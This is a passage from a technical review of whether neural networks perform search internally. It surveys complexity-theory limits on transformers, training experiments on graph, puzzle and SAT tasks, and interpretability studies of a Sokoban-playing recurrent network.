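Search also involves evaluating each candidate, which can itself take many steps. To judge a line of play, a network has to work out the position after a known series of moves. This means following a single sequence, with no branching. Liu and colleagues worked out how quickly a network can do this for finite automata, which update a state with each symbol.

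Their method treats each symbol as a rule for changing states. If a ball is under one of three cups, "swap the first two, then swap the last two" is a single rearrangement of the cups, and you can work it out without knowing where the ball is. A network can therefore combine the first and second swaps while it combines the third and fourth, then combine the results, and so on. A sequence of 100 swaps takes seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut of this kind, whose depth grows logarithmically with the sequence length. The shortcut's width grows with the square of the number of states, so it is impractical for a machine with a state for every possible chess position.

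Many automata need no extra depth for longer sequences. For example, two layers are enough to track a counter that moves left and right along a line and stops at the ends. Constant depth is possible for any automaton that breaks down into counters and resettable memories. Shuffles of five cups don't break down this way, and they have no constant-depth shortcut of reasonable width unless TC⁰ = NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that take majority votes. NC¹ allows the depth to grow logarithmically but uses only two-input gates.

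Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but no one has proved it, so this limit is conditional. AI has settled several questions in complexity theory this year, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Anthropic proved in November. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹. The theoretical computer science results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) don't include a separation of the two.

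Gradient descent finds shortcuts for automata. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. On every automaton, including the shuffles of five cups, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right, though the more complicated automata needed deeper networks. The networks had to output the state after every symbol, so they got much more feedback in training than a final answer alone would give. When most of those intermediate states were missing from the training data, the transformers often failed on the five-cup shuffles, while a recurrent network still learned them.

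### One layer can't compute parity

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves, without relying on unproven assumptions, that no one-layer transformer can compute the parity of all the bits in strings of every length. The proof measures how many bits of an average n-bit input would change the answer if flipped individually. This number is n for parity, but at most about √n, ignoring powers of log n, for any function that a one-layer transformer computes.

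This is because the final position gets information about the rest of the string only through a fixed number of weighted averages. Whatever the layer computes from them, its answer depends on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities in the input bits, and such inequalities are not very sensitive to single bit flips. In a majority vote, for example, one flipped bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied. Higher numerical precision doesn't help, because the proof already allows infinite precision.

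The theorem concerns one network of fixed size, so it is consistent with the one-layer parity network of Liu and colleagues, which gets wider as the strings get longer. Two layers are enough in principle, so one additional round of attention can make an impossible task possible, even when the task involves no search. The same paper constructs a four-layer transformer that avoids the unrealistic design choices of earlier constructions.

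### What fixed depth excludes and what writing adds

The standard general limit comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), in which William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Reachability in directed graphs is one of the hardest problems in the class NL, and most researchers believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL. If they are right, no fixed number of layers is enough for reachability on graphs of every size, even if the width grows polynomially. Sanford and colleagues similarly concluded in 2024 that depth has to grow logarithmically for connectivity, but their lower bound also rests on a conjecture, about how fast parallel computers can tell one large ring of nodes from two smaller ones.

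These limits concern graphs that grow without bound. They are less informative about real networks because the depth required grows only with the logarithm of the path length. If each round doubles the distance covered, a path of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds, and a 40-layer network has far more than that. If it fails on such a graph, lack of depth isn't a sufficient explanation.

Letting a transformer write out intermediate steps expands what it can compute more than adding layers does. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal found that a logarithmic number of written steps helps only slightly. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, transformers can simulate any finite automaton. With a polynomial number of steps and a small change to the architecture, they can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary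 computer solves in polynomial time. Recurrent networks have a similar advantage because they can take more steps on larger inputs.

### The globality barrier

A network may have enough layers for a search and still never learn it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, a 2024 paper by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, suggests a way to predict when this will happen. In its main example, 2n nodes form either one ring or two rings of n nodes each, and the network has to decide whether two marked nodes are connected. Path doubling would solve this in about log₂ n rounds. But any set of fewer than n edges forms only open chains, which are equally likely in both cases, so it gives no information about the answer, just as nine of the ten hidden bits give no information about their parity.

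The paper defines a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input symbols that together give a usable amount of information about the answer, for someone who also knows how often each symbol occurs in the input:

smallest |S| such that I(X_S, P̂_X; Y) ≥ n^{−O(1)}

X_S stands for the symbols at the positions in S, P̂_X for the symbol counts, and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side means that this information shrinks no faster than some inverse power of the input length n. A parity of k hidden bits has degree k, and the degree of the ring task grows with the size of the rings.

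Abbe, Bengio and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training can get a transformer above chance in a reasonable time exactly when the degree stays constant as inputs grow. This conjecture, the "globality barrier", has not been proved in general, but they proved that gradient descent fails on a related task whose inputs contain either one ring or three, under certain assumptions about the network and its training.

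The pessimistic half of the conjecture fits well with the results on hidden parities and with Lintilhac and Shaikh's upper bound on the error of their idealized learner. That bound includes a term that grows with the cube of the number of bits that must be considered jointly. The optimistic half is more doubtful. The parity of all the bits in a string has degree zero, because the symbol counts determine the answer, yet transformers have great trouble learning it.

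The barrier applies to training on only questions and final answers. If the training data also show the walk around the ring node by node, each written step depends only on the last node and the edge that leaves it, so its degree is small. Giving the network room to write without showing it what to write doesn't remove the barrier. Easier examples can also help, as they did for Wang and colleagues, because a mixture of short and long problems is a different training distribution with a lower degree.

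### Holding many branches in one thought

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model commits to one token at a time, and the text doesn't record the alternatives. In a continuous chain of thought, the model instead feeds its final vector back in as the next input. Zhu, Hao and colleagues showed in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that such a vector can represent several branches of a search at once.

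They gave each node of a graph its own direction in the vector space. After c steps, the thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ_{v ∈ V_c} e_v

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start and e_v is the vector for node v. In the next pass, attention finds every edge that leaves a node in V_c and adds the node at its other end. The set therefore grows outward by one step in every direction. At the end, the network compares the thought with two possible destinations and chooses the one it contains.

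This is breadth-first search, and a two-layer transformer can carry it out. If every node is within eight steps of the start, eight continuous thoughts cover the graph, however many branches it has. By contrast, a written depth-first search of 1,000 nodes can take up to 1,998 moves. The vector must again be wide, because each node needs its own direction and its share of the vector shrinks as the set grows. With 10,000 nodes in the set, each contributes a hundredth of the vector's length.

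According to Ma and Sojoudi, Zhu and colleagues later proved that two-layer transformers can learn reachability this way, with the overlapping branches emerging during training. The proof covers only simplified models on graph problems, so it doesn't establish that language models use continuous thoughts for search.

### Where one pass is enough

A network can easily search in parallel within one forward pass when the prompt lists all the options and a moderate number of layers can work out their consequences. The clearest cases are choosing a route through a listed graph and testing a few thousand rules against a set of examples. The network must be wide enough to hold the candidates, but it can handle long paths because each layer can double the length of path covered.

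Other tasks, such as depth-first search that always takes neighbors in the listed order, require steps that no known method can rearrange. In 1985, John Reif proved that working out which of two nodes such a search visits first is as hard to speed up by parallel computing as any problem in P. Most researchers believe that some problems in P can't be sped up much this way. If so, no network whose depth grows logarithmically can predict the order of visits on all graphs, even though it can determine which nodes are reachable. A network would then need recurrence or written intermediate steps to reproduce a sequential search exactly, but it may not need them to find the answer.

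Chess is in between. In one pass, a network can examine some moves to a limited depth, and it has to use learned heuristics to choose which ones. A network cannot recover a long input from its full-strength hash by search, either in a single pass or by writing out its steps, because there are far too many candidates.

These limits describe what a network could do, but they don't make training more likely to produce search, even when it fits in one pass. They are more useful for ruling search out. If the search a task requires doesn't fit in one pass and a network still answers well in a single pass, it must be exploiting some pattern in its inputs that the hardest cases lack.

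## Training experiments on graphs and puzzles

When a network fails at a task that seems to need search, it may be too shallow or too narrow to represent the search. Gradient descent may also fail to find a search the network could represent, or a shortcut may fit the training data just as well. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the network the same and changing the training examples or the intermediate steps shown in them. In most such experiments, the network could represent a solution, and small changes in training often determined whether it learned one.

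### Graphs that leave no shortcut

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next node on a path from a start node to a goal node in a directed graph without cycles. They generated new graphs throughout training, so the examples never ran out.

They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a search must look ahead to identify the correct turn. If the goal is five steps away and the only wrong turn reaches a dead end after two, the lookahead is 2, because two steps are enough to rule out the wrong turn. It would be 5 only if a wrong branch were at least five steps long.

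Saparov and colleagues generated their training graphs in three ways. "Naïve" graphs have random edges, and nearly all of them have a lookahead of 1 or 2. With 41 nodes, a lookahead above 6 is extremely unlikely. "Star" graphs have several chains of equal length leading away from the start, with the goal at the end of one. "Balanced" graphs begin with a chain from the start to the goal and add wrong branches that are at least as long. They also have a chain leading into the start and extra nodes and edges. Without these, the start would be the only node with no incoming edge, and a network could exploit regularities like that. All lookaheads were equally common in the balanced graphs.

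Each network had six layers with one attention head per layer, took inputs of 128 tokens, enough for 41 nodes, and trained on 883 million examples. The network trained on naïve graphs did poorly at larger lookaheads, even at 5, which it had occasionally seen in training. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naïve ones. The one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. Since all three had the same architecture, the first network failed because its training data rarely required looking more than two steps ahead, not because of a limit on what six layers can represent.

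Another network, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing higher. To find out why, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time, noted which changes affected the answer, and worked out what information each important weight depended on. In almost all of the graphs they examined, the trained networks used path doubling, in which each node's position holds a set of nodes reachable from it and attention merges overlapping sets. They found no sign of this in an untrained network.

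The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than their training graphs required, so they never had to double the distance at every layer during training. This explains why the network trained up to 12 failed not far beyond 12. It had learned a general method, but only to the extent that its training examples required.

Saparov and colleagues counted a graph as explained if they could trace an unbroken series of merges along the correct path, and they discarded attention that didn't fit this pattern. Their analysis therefore shows how the network assembles the correct path more clearly than how it rejects the wrong ones. If the network merges sets for every node at once, as they believe, it has the information to compare the start node's neighbors.

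### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

Balanced training worked much less well on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned even the training distribution within 236 million examples fell almost to zero. Eight layers are plenty for path doubling, so the networks probably failed because gradient descent rarely found the method.

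Larger networks didn't find a good solution more reliably. They reached a mediocre one sooner, but the further training they needed to reach a good one showed no clear relation to their size. This comparison used graphs of 31 nodes, so it doesn't directly test whether a much larger network could learn the graphs on which the small ones failed. Saparov and colleagues leave open the possibility that much larger models, or training that starts with easy graphs, might do better.

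They also had networks write out the search step by step. The network saw the graph and a record of the nodes visited so far, and had to predict the next node in a depth-first search. This made the search easier to represent, and three layers were enough for every graph size tested. That fits Ma and Sojoudi's result that two layers can carry out such a search. Larger graphs were still harder to learn and took more training. Bigger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the total did not fall. A second format, in which the network first selected a visited node and then one of its unvisited neighbors, had the same problem.

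### One hard decision among easy ones

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reduced the problem to a single decision and found that ordinary language-model training still failed. Their "path-star" graphs have the same shape as the stars above, but the model has to write the whole path. Here is a small one:

7 → 3 → 9 → 4

7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The prompt lists the six edges in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8.

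Training uses teacher forcing, so when the network predicts the 1, its input already includes the 5, and it only has to look up the edge that begins with 5. It can get the 8 from the 1 in the same way, and neither lookup involves the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, it predicts the 1 and the 8 correctly, and these nodes then contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

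That leaves the choice between 3 and 5. To choose correctly, the network has to trace the arm back from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5, and a mistake at any point makes the result useless. With |C| possible operations at each of l steps, there are |C|^l possible sequences, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that only the correct one beats guessing. Parity is hard because of the same lack of partial credit. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, notes that other researchers have written parity as a path-star problem, so choosing the first node is at least as hard as parity.

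Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, the recurrent design that had learned in-context parity. Trained on 200,000 graphs, all three fitted the data perfectly. On new graphs with d arms, they chose the right arm about one time in d, no better than chance. Given a random first node, they almost always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

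The same networks succeeded when they had to write the path backwards, as 8, 1, 5, 7. Each node on the way back has exactly one incoming edge, so the network has no choices to make. A network could in principle trace the path backwards internally and then write it forwards, so solving path-star doesn't require searching or comparing the arms.

### Ways of restoring the signal

Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the revealed nodes with a dummy symbol, which makes the shortcut impossible. Most networks then couldn't fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, though, networks did learn the task, and they learned to predict the nodes nearest the goal first.

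Frydenlund showed that removing the cheat isn't necessary. Eight-layer networks trained in the ordinary way failed on graphs of only nine nodes, even with 100 million examples. On small graphs, any of the following changes made the task learnable:

- hiding some of the revealed nodes
- asking for the path to a node partway along an arm
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on trees and testing on plain arms

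Each of these changes adds easier versions of the hard decision. In the example, choosing the arm that contains 5 takes one lookup, the arm that contains 1 takes two, and the arm that contains 8 takes three. The network can learn them in that order, much as gradient descent learns a staircase function one variable at a time. Frydenlund uses this to explain why Saparov and colleagues succeeded on a similar-looking task. Their graphs varied in length and shape, while path-star training had used graphs of one size. But all the changes stopped working as the arms got longer or as more arms were added.

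Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that choosing an arm isn't the difficult part. The network first had to list the two ends of every arm in pairs, such as 3 with 4 and 5 with 8. This requires no decision about the goal, but only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The networks learned which nodes were ends and could even sort them, but couldn't match them up. They had not learned to follow several edges in a single forward pass.

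Multi-token prediction restores the signal by having the network predict several upcoming nodes at once during training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. With 500,000 training graphs, predicting one extra node raised accuracy from 50% (chance) to 100%. For a simplified two-layer version, they proved that the first layer learns to find the goal and the second learns to look up the node before it. The extra predictions are used only in training. At test time the network writes one node per forward pass as usual, so a network trained without the extra predictions could also have represented the solution.

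Multi-token prediction isn't a fully reliable remedy. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on star graphs with five arms of length five. Only a network trained to predict the order of later tokens solved them perfectly. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) proposes giving the network several steps without output before each token, and reports that this delay works better than predicting all the tokens at once.

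Ordinary left-to-right training can solve the path-star task with enough data. Although *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes next-token training as failing on path-star however much data it gets, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained standard transformers to perfect accuracy in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*. The networks had to predict the list of edges as well as the path, which made learning much faster. Accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. The network seems to have learned to follow single edges at the first jump and to chain them at the second. The number of examples needed rose steeply with the size of the graph.

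### Which direction the branches point

Trainin and colleagues also trained diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order. These needed far fewer examples, because they filled in the path from the goal back to the start. On graphs with junctions at both ends, they began at a node in the middle and worked outwards. When they had to produce only the node after the start, their advantage disappeared. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models had found a shortcut instead of learning to look ahead.

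A task with many forward branches therefore does not require search if working in another order avoids them. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tried binary trees, in which every node on the way to the goal has two continuations. The revealed nodes no longer determine the next one, and models given ordinary next-token training began to learn the task as the data grew. But each node still has only one parent, so tracing back from the goal remains easy. Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs are a better test because many of their nodes have several parents.

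3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many logical conditions at once, is an even better test, because a solver generally can't avoid the choices by working in a different direction. In the same study by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, networks trained to predict only the next token solved 10.4% of these problems, while networks trained to predict seven tokens at once solved 87.5%. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the gain was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%. The 3-SAT result doesn't show that the better network compares candidate solutions, because the proof about tracing back from the goal covers only star graphs.

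### Backtracking against repeated attempts

A network can also search by writing out its steps, though this may not be worth the extra computation. In Countdown, the player combines four numbers to reach a target. To make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, a player might start with 96 − 78 = 18 and then try 22 − 11 = 11. Since 18 and 11 don't make 16, the player goes back to 18, tries 22 / 11 = 2 instead, and gets 18 − 2 = 16.

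Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained a backtracking model on complete records of such searches, including the dead ends, and a direct model on correct solutions only. The backtracking model could generate up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model made many independent attempts, and a checker picked out a correct one if there was any. Both models were tested with the same amount of compute on 200 new Countdown puzzles and 200 new hard Sudoku puzzles. The direct model did better on Countdown, and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

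Search depth is part of the explanation. Countdown with four numbers takes only three operations and has 1,152 possible search paths, so a few dozen varied attempts can explore much of the search space. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, and a model making independent attempts has to start over whenever one goes wrong. To test this, Qin and colleagues chained two Countdown puzzles together, and the direct model's lead shrank or reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the backtracking model's lead shrank for models with 38 million parameters, though the results for smaller models were unclear.

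The training records also limited the backtracking model. They came from a depth-first search that solved only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, and the model learned to repeat its mistakes. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters made no difference on Countdown, while the direct model kept improving. Leaving one step of the search out of the records raised the number of puzzles solved from 102 to 124 out of 200, apparently because the model worked out the missing step internally. So the original model could represent a better search than the one it had learned, but training rewarded it for copying the records.

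Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of faithful copying, changed this. The backtracking model now solved nearly 70% of the Countdown puzzles, more than the search it had learned from, and its pattern of mistakes became less like that of the original search. The direct model now solved over 40% of the puzzles on its first attempt, but further attempts hardly helped because nearly all its attempts at a puzzle were alike. It could already solve those first-attempt puzzles within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, so training had turned a search that the checker carried out over many attempts into an amortized solution.

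### Why full histories mislead a learned verifier

Backtracking depends on recognizing when a line of search has failed. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied this step on its own, mainly with 3-SAT problems of 50 variables. The model chooses which variable to set and when to go back, while ordinary software works out the immediate consequences of each choice.

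Suppose that one condition requires A or B to be false, and another requires that A is false, B is true, or C is false. If the model sets A to true, the software sets B to false. If the model then sets C to true, it violates the second condition and should go back and set C to false. The right decision depends only on the current values and the conditions, not on what the model tried earlier.

A transformer trained on complete search records has access to the earlier steps as well as the current state. In records from a single solver, the history is correlated with the solver's next action, and next-token training rewards the use of any correlation that improves prediction. Phua and colleagues collected 28,420 pairs of search histories that had led to the same state. The transformer preferred the same action in only 71% of the pairs. When they blocked attention to earlier decisions, so that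 only the problem and the current state were visible, agreement rose to 100%, as the design guarantees.

They also tested how many problems each network could solve, with and without the history in its input:

| Network and training data | Full history as input | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, full records | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Transformer with earlier decisions blocked, full records | 28.9% | 93.4% |
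| Ordinary transformer, 5,000 single states | not tested | 69.3% |
| Ordinary transformer, 100,000 single states | not tested | 93.0% |
| Small feedforward network, 100,000 single states | not tested | 99.2% |

The ordinary transformer can represent the rule, since it learned the rule when trained on single states. When trained on full records, it instead learned a rule that fitted the training data but depended on the history. Randomly deleting earlier decisions during training, or keeping only the last three, didn't fix this. The blocked network also does worse with full histories, but for a different reason, which is that long inputs put the current state at positions that didn't occur in training.

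A history can also make the task harder by scattering the information the network needs. In a depth-first walk through a tree, the network has to identify which of a node's k children it has already visited. If that information is spread over k separate places in the history, and the network retrieves each piece correctly with probability r, it retrieves all of them correctly with probability r^k. At 98% per child, that is 85% for eight children and 27% for 64. Listing the visited children again at each step solved the problem.

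All this concerns contradictions the software has already exposed. A more capable verifier would recognize a dead end before any condition fails, which requires lookahead. Phua and colleagues tried to train such a verifier and saw no benefit.

### Small recurrent networks

Researchers also use Sudoku to test whether repeated internal computation leads a network to search without writing out intermediate steps. The usual benchmark, Sudoku-Extreme, has 1,000 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles. The puzzles take 22 backtracking steps on average, according to *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025). One of the best-known networks for this benchmark is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as two interacting transformer modules with 27 million parameters in total. The modules update their internal states repeatedly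 before the network gives an answer.

Recurrent networks of this kind do well. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports scores from 55.0% to 98.75% for reasoning models trained by gradient descent on 1,000 puzzles. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports 0% for networks that predict the whole grid directly, and concludes that single-pass networks can't solve such puzzles whatever their capacity. That conclusion is too strong, because a Sudoku grid has a fixed size and the theorems about growing inputs therefore don't rule out a single-pass solution. A network trained on 1,000 puzzles may fail because it has too little data to find one.

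High scores don't show that the recurrent networks search, either. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's internal states made little gradual progress on Sudoku. They tended to stay near a stable but wrong configuration, and once they got close to the right one, the network needed only a few more steps. The paper compares this to guessing. Giving the network several attempts at each puzzle from different perspectives raised its accuracy considerably, as one would expect if it often settles on a wrong configuration by chance. The network in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* makes several attempts internally by following multiple trajectories, and it outperforms earlier recurrent networks. Following several trajectories is a search only if something evaluates them on the puzzle at hand and selects among them.

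*The Lagrangian Brain* separates learning the rules of Sudoku from learning to solve it. Its network learns the rules without gradient descent, by counting which patterns always hold in 1,000 solved grids. This yields exactly the game's 7,290 prohibitions (810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, times nine digits). A solving process designed in advance then adjusts the grid for as long as the puzzle takes, and it solves the hardest public puzzles. The rules are evidently easy to extract from 1,000 examples. The difficult part for gradient-trained networks is probably the solving process, which this network's designers supplied.

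Mazes, the other common benchmark for these networks, are easier than Sudoku in one respect. A front that spreads outwards from the goal finds the shortest path without guessing and backtracking, whereas a wrong digit in Sudoku can look fine for many moves before it causes a contradiction. The network in *The Lagrangian Brain* used such a front to solve a maze of 240 × 240 cells, 64 times the area of its training mazes.

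### Searching only during training

Long plans don't necessarily require search at run time. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained networks to estimate how far each available action is from reaching a goal. During training, a best-first search used these estimates to decide which actions to explore, and its results improved the estimates. Afterwards, a network could often solve new problems by taking the action with the best estimate at every step. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, a network trained on problems with fewer than 30 blocks solved problems with 488.

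The method works because Blocksworld has a general strategy that a network can learn. It worked less well on Floortile, a tile-painting task, where the search never solved all the training problems. Aichmüller and colleagues expect that the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has no perfect general strategy, so a trained network may still need search on hard levels. A trained network can therefore need less search to find a Blocksworld plan with hundreds of moves than to find a much shorter Sokoban solution.

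## What has been found inside networks that play games and solve puzzles

A network's moves don't show whether it searched for them, so researchers have examined the activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) of a few trained networks. The best understood is a small Sokoban network that seems to compare alternative paths in a crude way. A chess network clearly looks ahead, but the evidence that it chooses its move by comparing lines of play is weaker.

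### What each test can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. If a probe can predict an agent's tenth move before the agent makes its first, the activations contain information about future moves, but this doesn't show that the network considered alternatives. A commuter who takes the same route every day could name the fourth turn in advance without thinking about other roads. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights.

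An intervention changes some activations in the middle of a computation. If an investigator overwrites "left" with "right" and the agent then goes right, the network was using that information. But an investigator can overwrite a memorized route just as easily as one the network selected from several, so a successful intervention provides little evidence of how the network produced the plan.

A recurrent network can also run for longer on the same input before it acts. If the extra steps improve its answers, it may be searching, but any process that gradually corrects its own errors, such as a front spreading through a maze, would also produce this improvement. A network whose answers don't improve may still be searching, because a parallel search can finish within a fixed number of layers.

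Direct evidence of search requires finding at least two candidates represented in the activations and intervening to show that the network's choice depends on how it evaluates them. For example, if an investigator makes a dead end look open to the network, it should stop rejecting the path that leads there. Few studies have produced both kinds of evidence.

### A Sokoban network that does better with more time

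In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. A box in a corner cannot be moved again, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer squares are walls.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game's rules or a planning algorithm. Their best design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a grid of numbers that matches the board and updates each square from its neighbors. The usual version has three such layers and runs through them three times per move, for nine rounds of computation. Its memory carries over to the next move.

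After a billion steps of play, the DRC solved 99% of the test levels. A large ResNet, which isn't recurrent, solved 96%. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN, solved only 57%, so building the structure of a search into the network evidently didn't help here.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, arguing that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and use extra time well. The DRC lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes after training on four. When the researchers forced the network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid-shaped memory, gained nothing from waiting.

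These results could come from a network that searches or from one with good local rules that take several rounds to spread across the board. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and worked out why waiting helps. When the network acted without waiting on levels that it could solve only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which often blocked the rest. Six idle steps were enough to prevent this.

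Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. When they gave the agent six idle steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They then retrained it with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The retrained agents stood still more often and walked in circles less, while the total time they spent on both stayed roughly constant. Training seems to have rewarded the agent for delaying until its plan was ready.

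### Plans that researchers can read and rewrite

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

Bush and colleagues' main probe predicted, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, or that the agent would never do so. The probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square and had 160 weights, so it could hardly have solved the level itself. It did far better than a probe that read the raw board. Drawn as arrows, its predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with nearly every round of computation.

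Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 small levels in which the agent, or a box, could take a short or a long route. By default, the agent took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and pointed the first square towards the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push the box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

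Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on positions from hard levels, where it is more difficult to knock the agent off course. Their results show how far apart reading and using can be. The figures in the second column are F1 scores, which count both missed and false predictions, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Probe | Predictive score | Interventions that worked, average | Best of three alternative directions |
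|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of future box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's own future steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The second probe predicts fairly well, but changing the activations it reads rarely changes the agent's behavior. This is probably because the agent's steps follow from its plan for the boxes whenever it is pushing one. The box probe predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

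A readable plan doesn't require recurrence either. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet that computes its plan afresh in a single pass for every move, and the same kind of box probe scored 84.5 on it. The plan improved from the early to the middle layers but not from one move to the next. The ResNet solved fewer levels than the DRC, so its plans were wrong more often, though they were equally readable.

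Bush and colleagues watched the DRC form its plan and saw arrows growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a path hit a problem and a longer one replaced it. They called this parallelized bidirectional search, based on examples rather than measurements. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They saw it change its plan, but found no two plans present at once and nothing that represented the value of each. The extra time the network needed on a level was also only weakly related to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do on it.

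However, their probe was badly suited to finding rejected plans. It was trained to predict what the agent would eventually do, so training penalized it for detecting a path that the network represented and then dropped.

### How a path grows, fails and gives way to another

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by several of the same researchers, examines the weights of the DRC instead of using probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The paper finds that 59 of these 96 channels represent paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed to the right.

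To check the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous move, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of that gap exists because there are more path channels, but erasing only 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

Planning starts from the picture of the board. Fixed patterns of weights put small positive values next to each box and each target, in the channels for directions that might connect them. These values are the starts of paths, which other weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen one square at a time. If "right" is active on one square, the forward kernel activates "right" on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel lengthens the path from the target towards the box. Other kernels turn corners,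 but their weights are smaller, so a path continues straight when it can.

Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. These negative values also allow the network to abandon a path. The paper follows one case on a 20 × 20 level:

1. Working back from the target, the path reaches a junction where it could go straight on or turn. Straight on wins because those kernels are stronger.
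2. The path runs into a wall, turns, and then reaches a second wall, where it can't go any further.
3. The second wall produces a strong negative value. The same kernels that lengthened the path now carry this value back along it, square by square.
4. The "straight on" activation at the junction weakens, and the turn that had lost out begins to grow.
5. The new path meets the one that has been growing forwards from the box, and the network has a complete route.

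The researchers then made the negative values at the wall positive. The network kept the bad path and tried to connect the two ends straight through the wall. On a sample of similar moments from 512 levels, the same change kept a fading path from disappearing in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for moves in the next ten steps or so, probably because other processes also produce negative values there.

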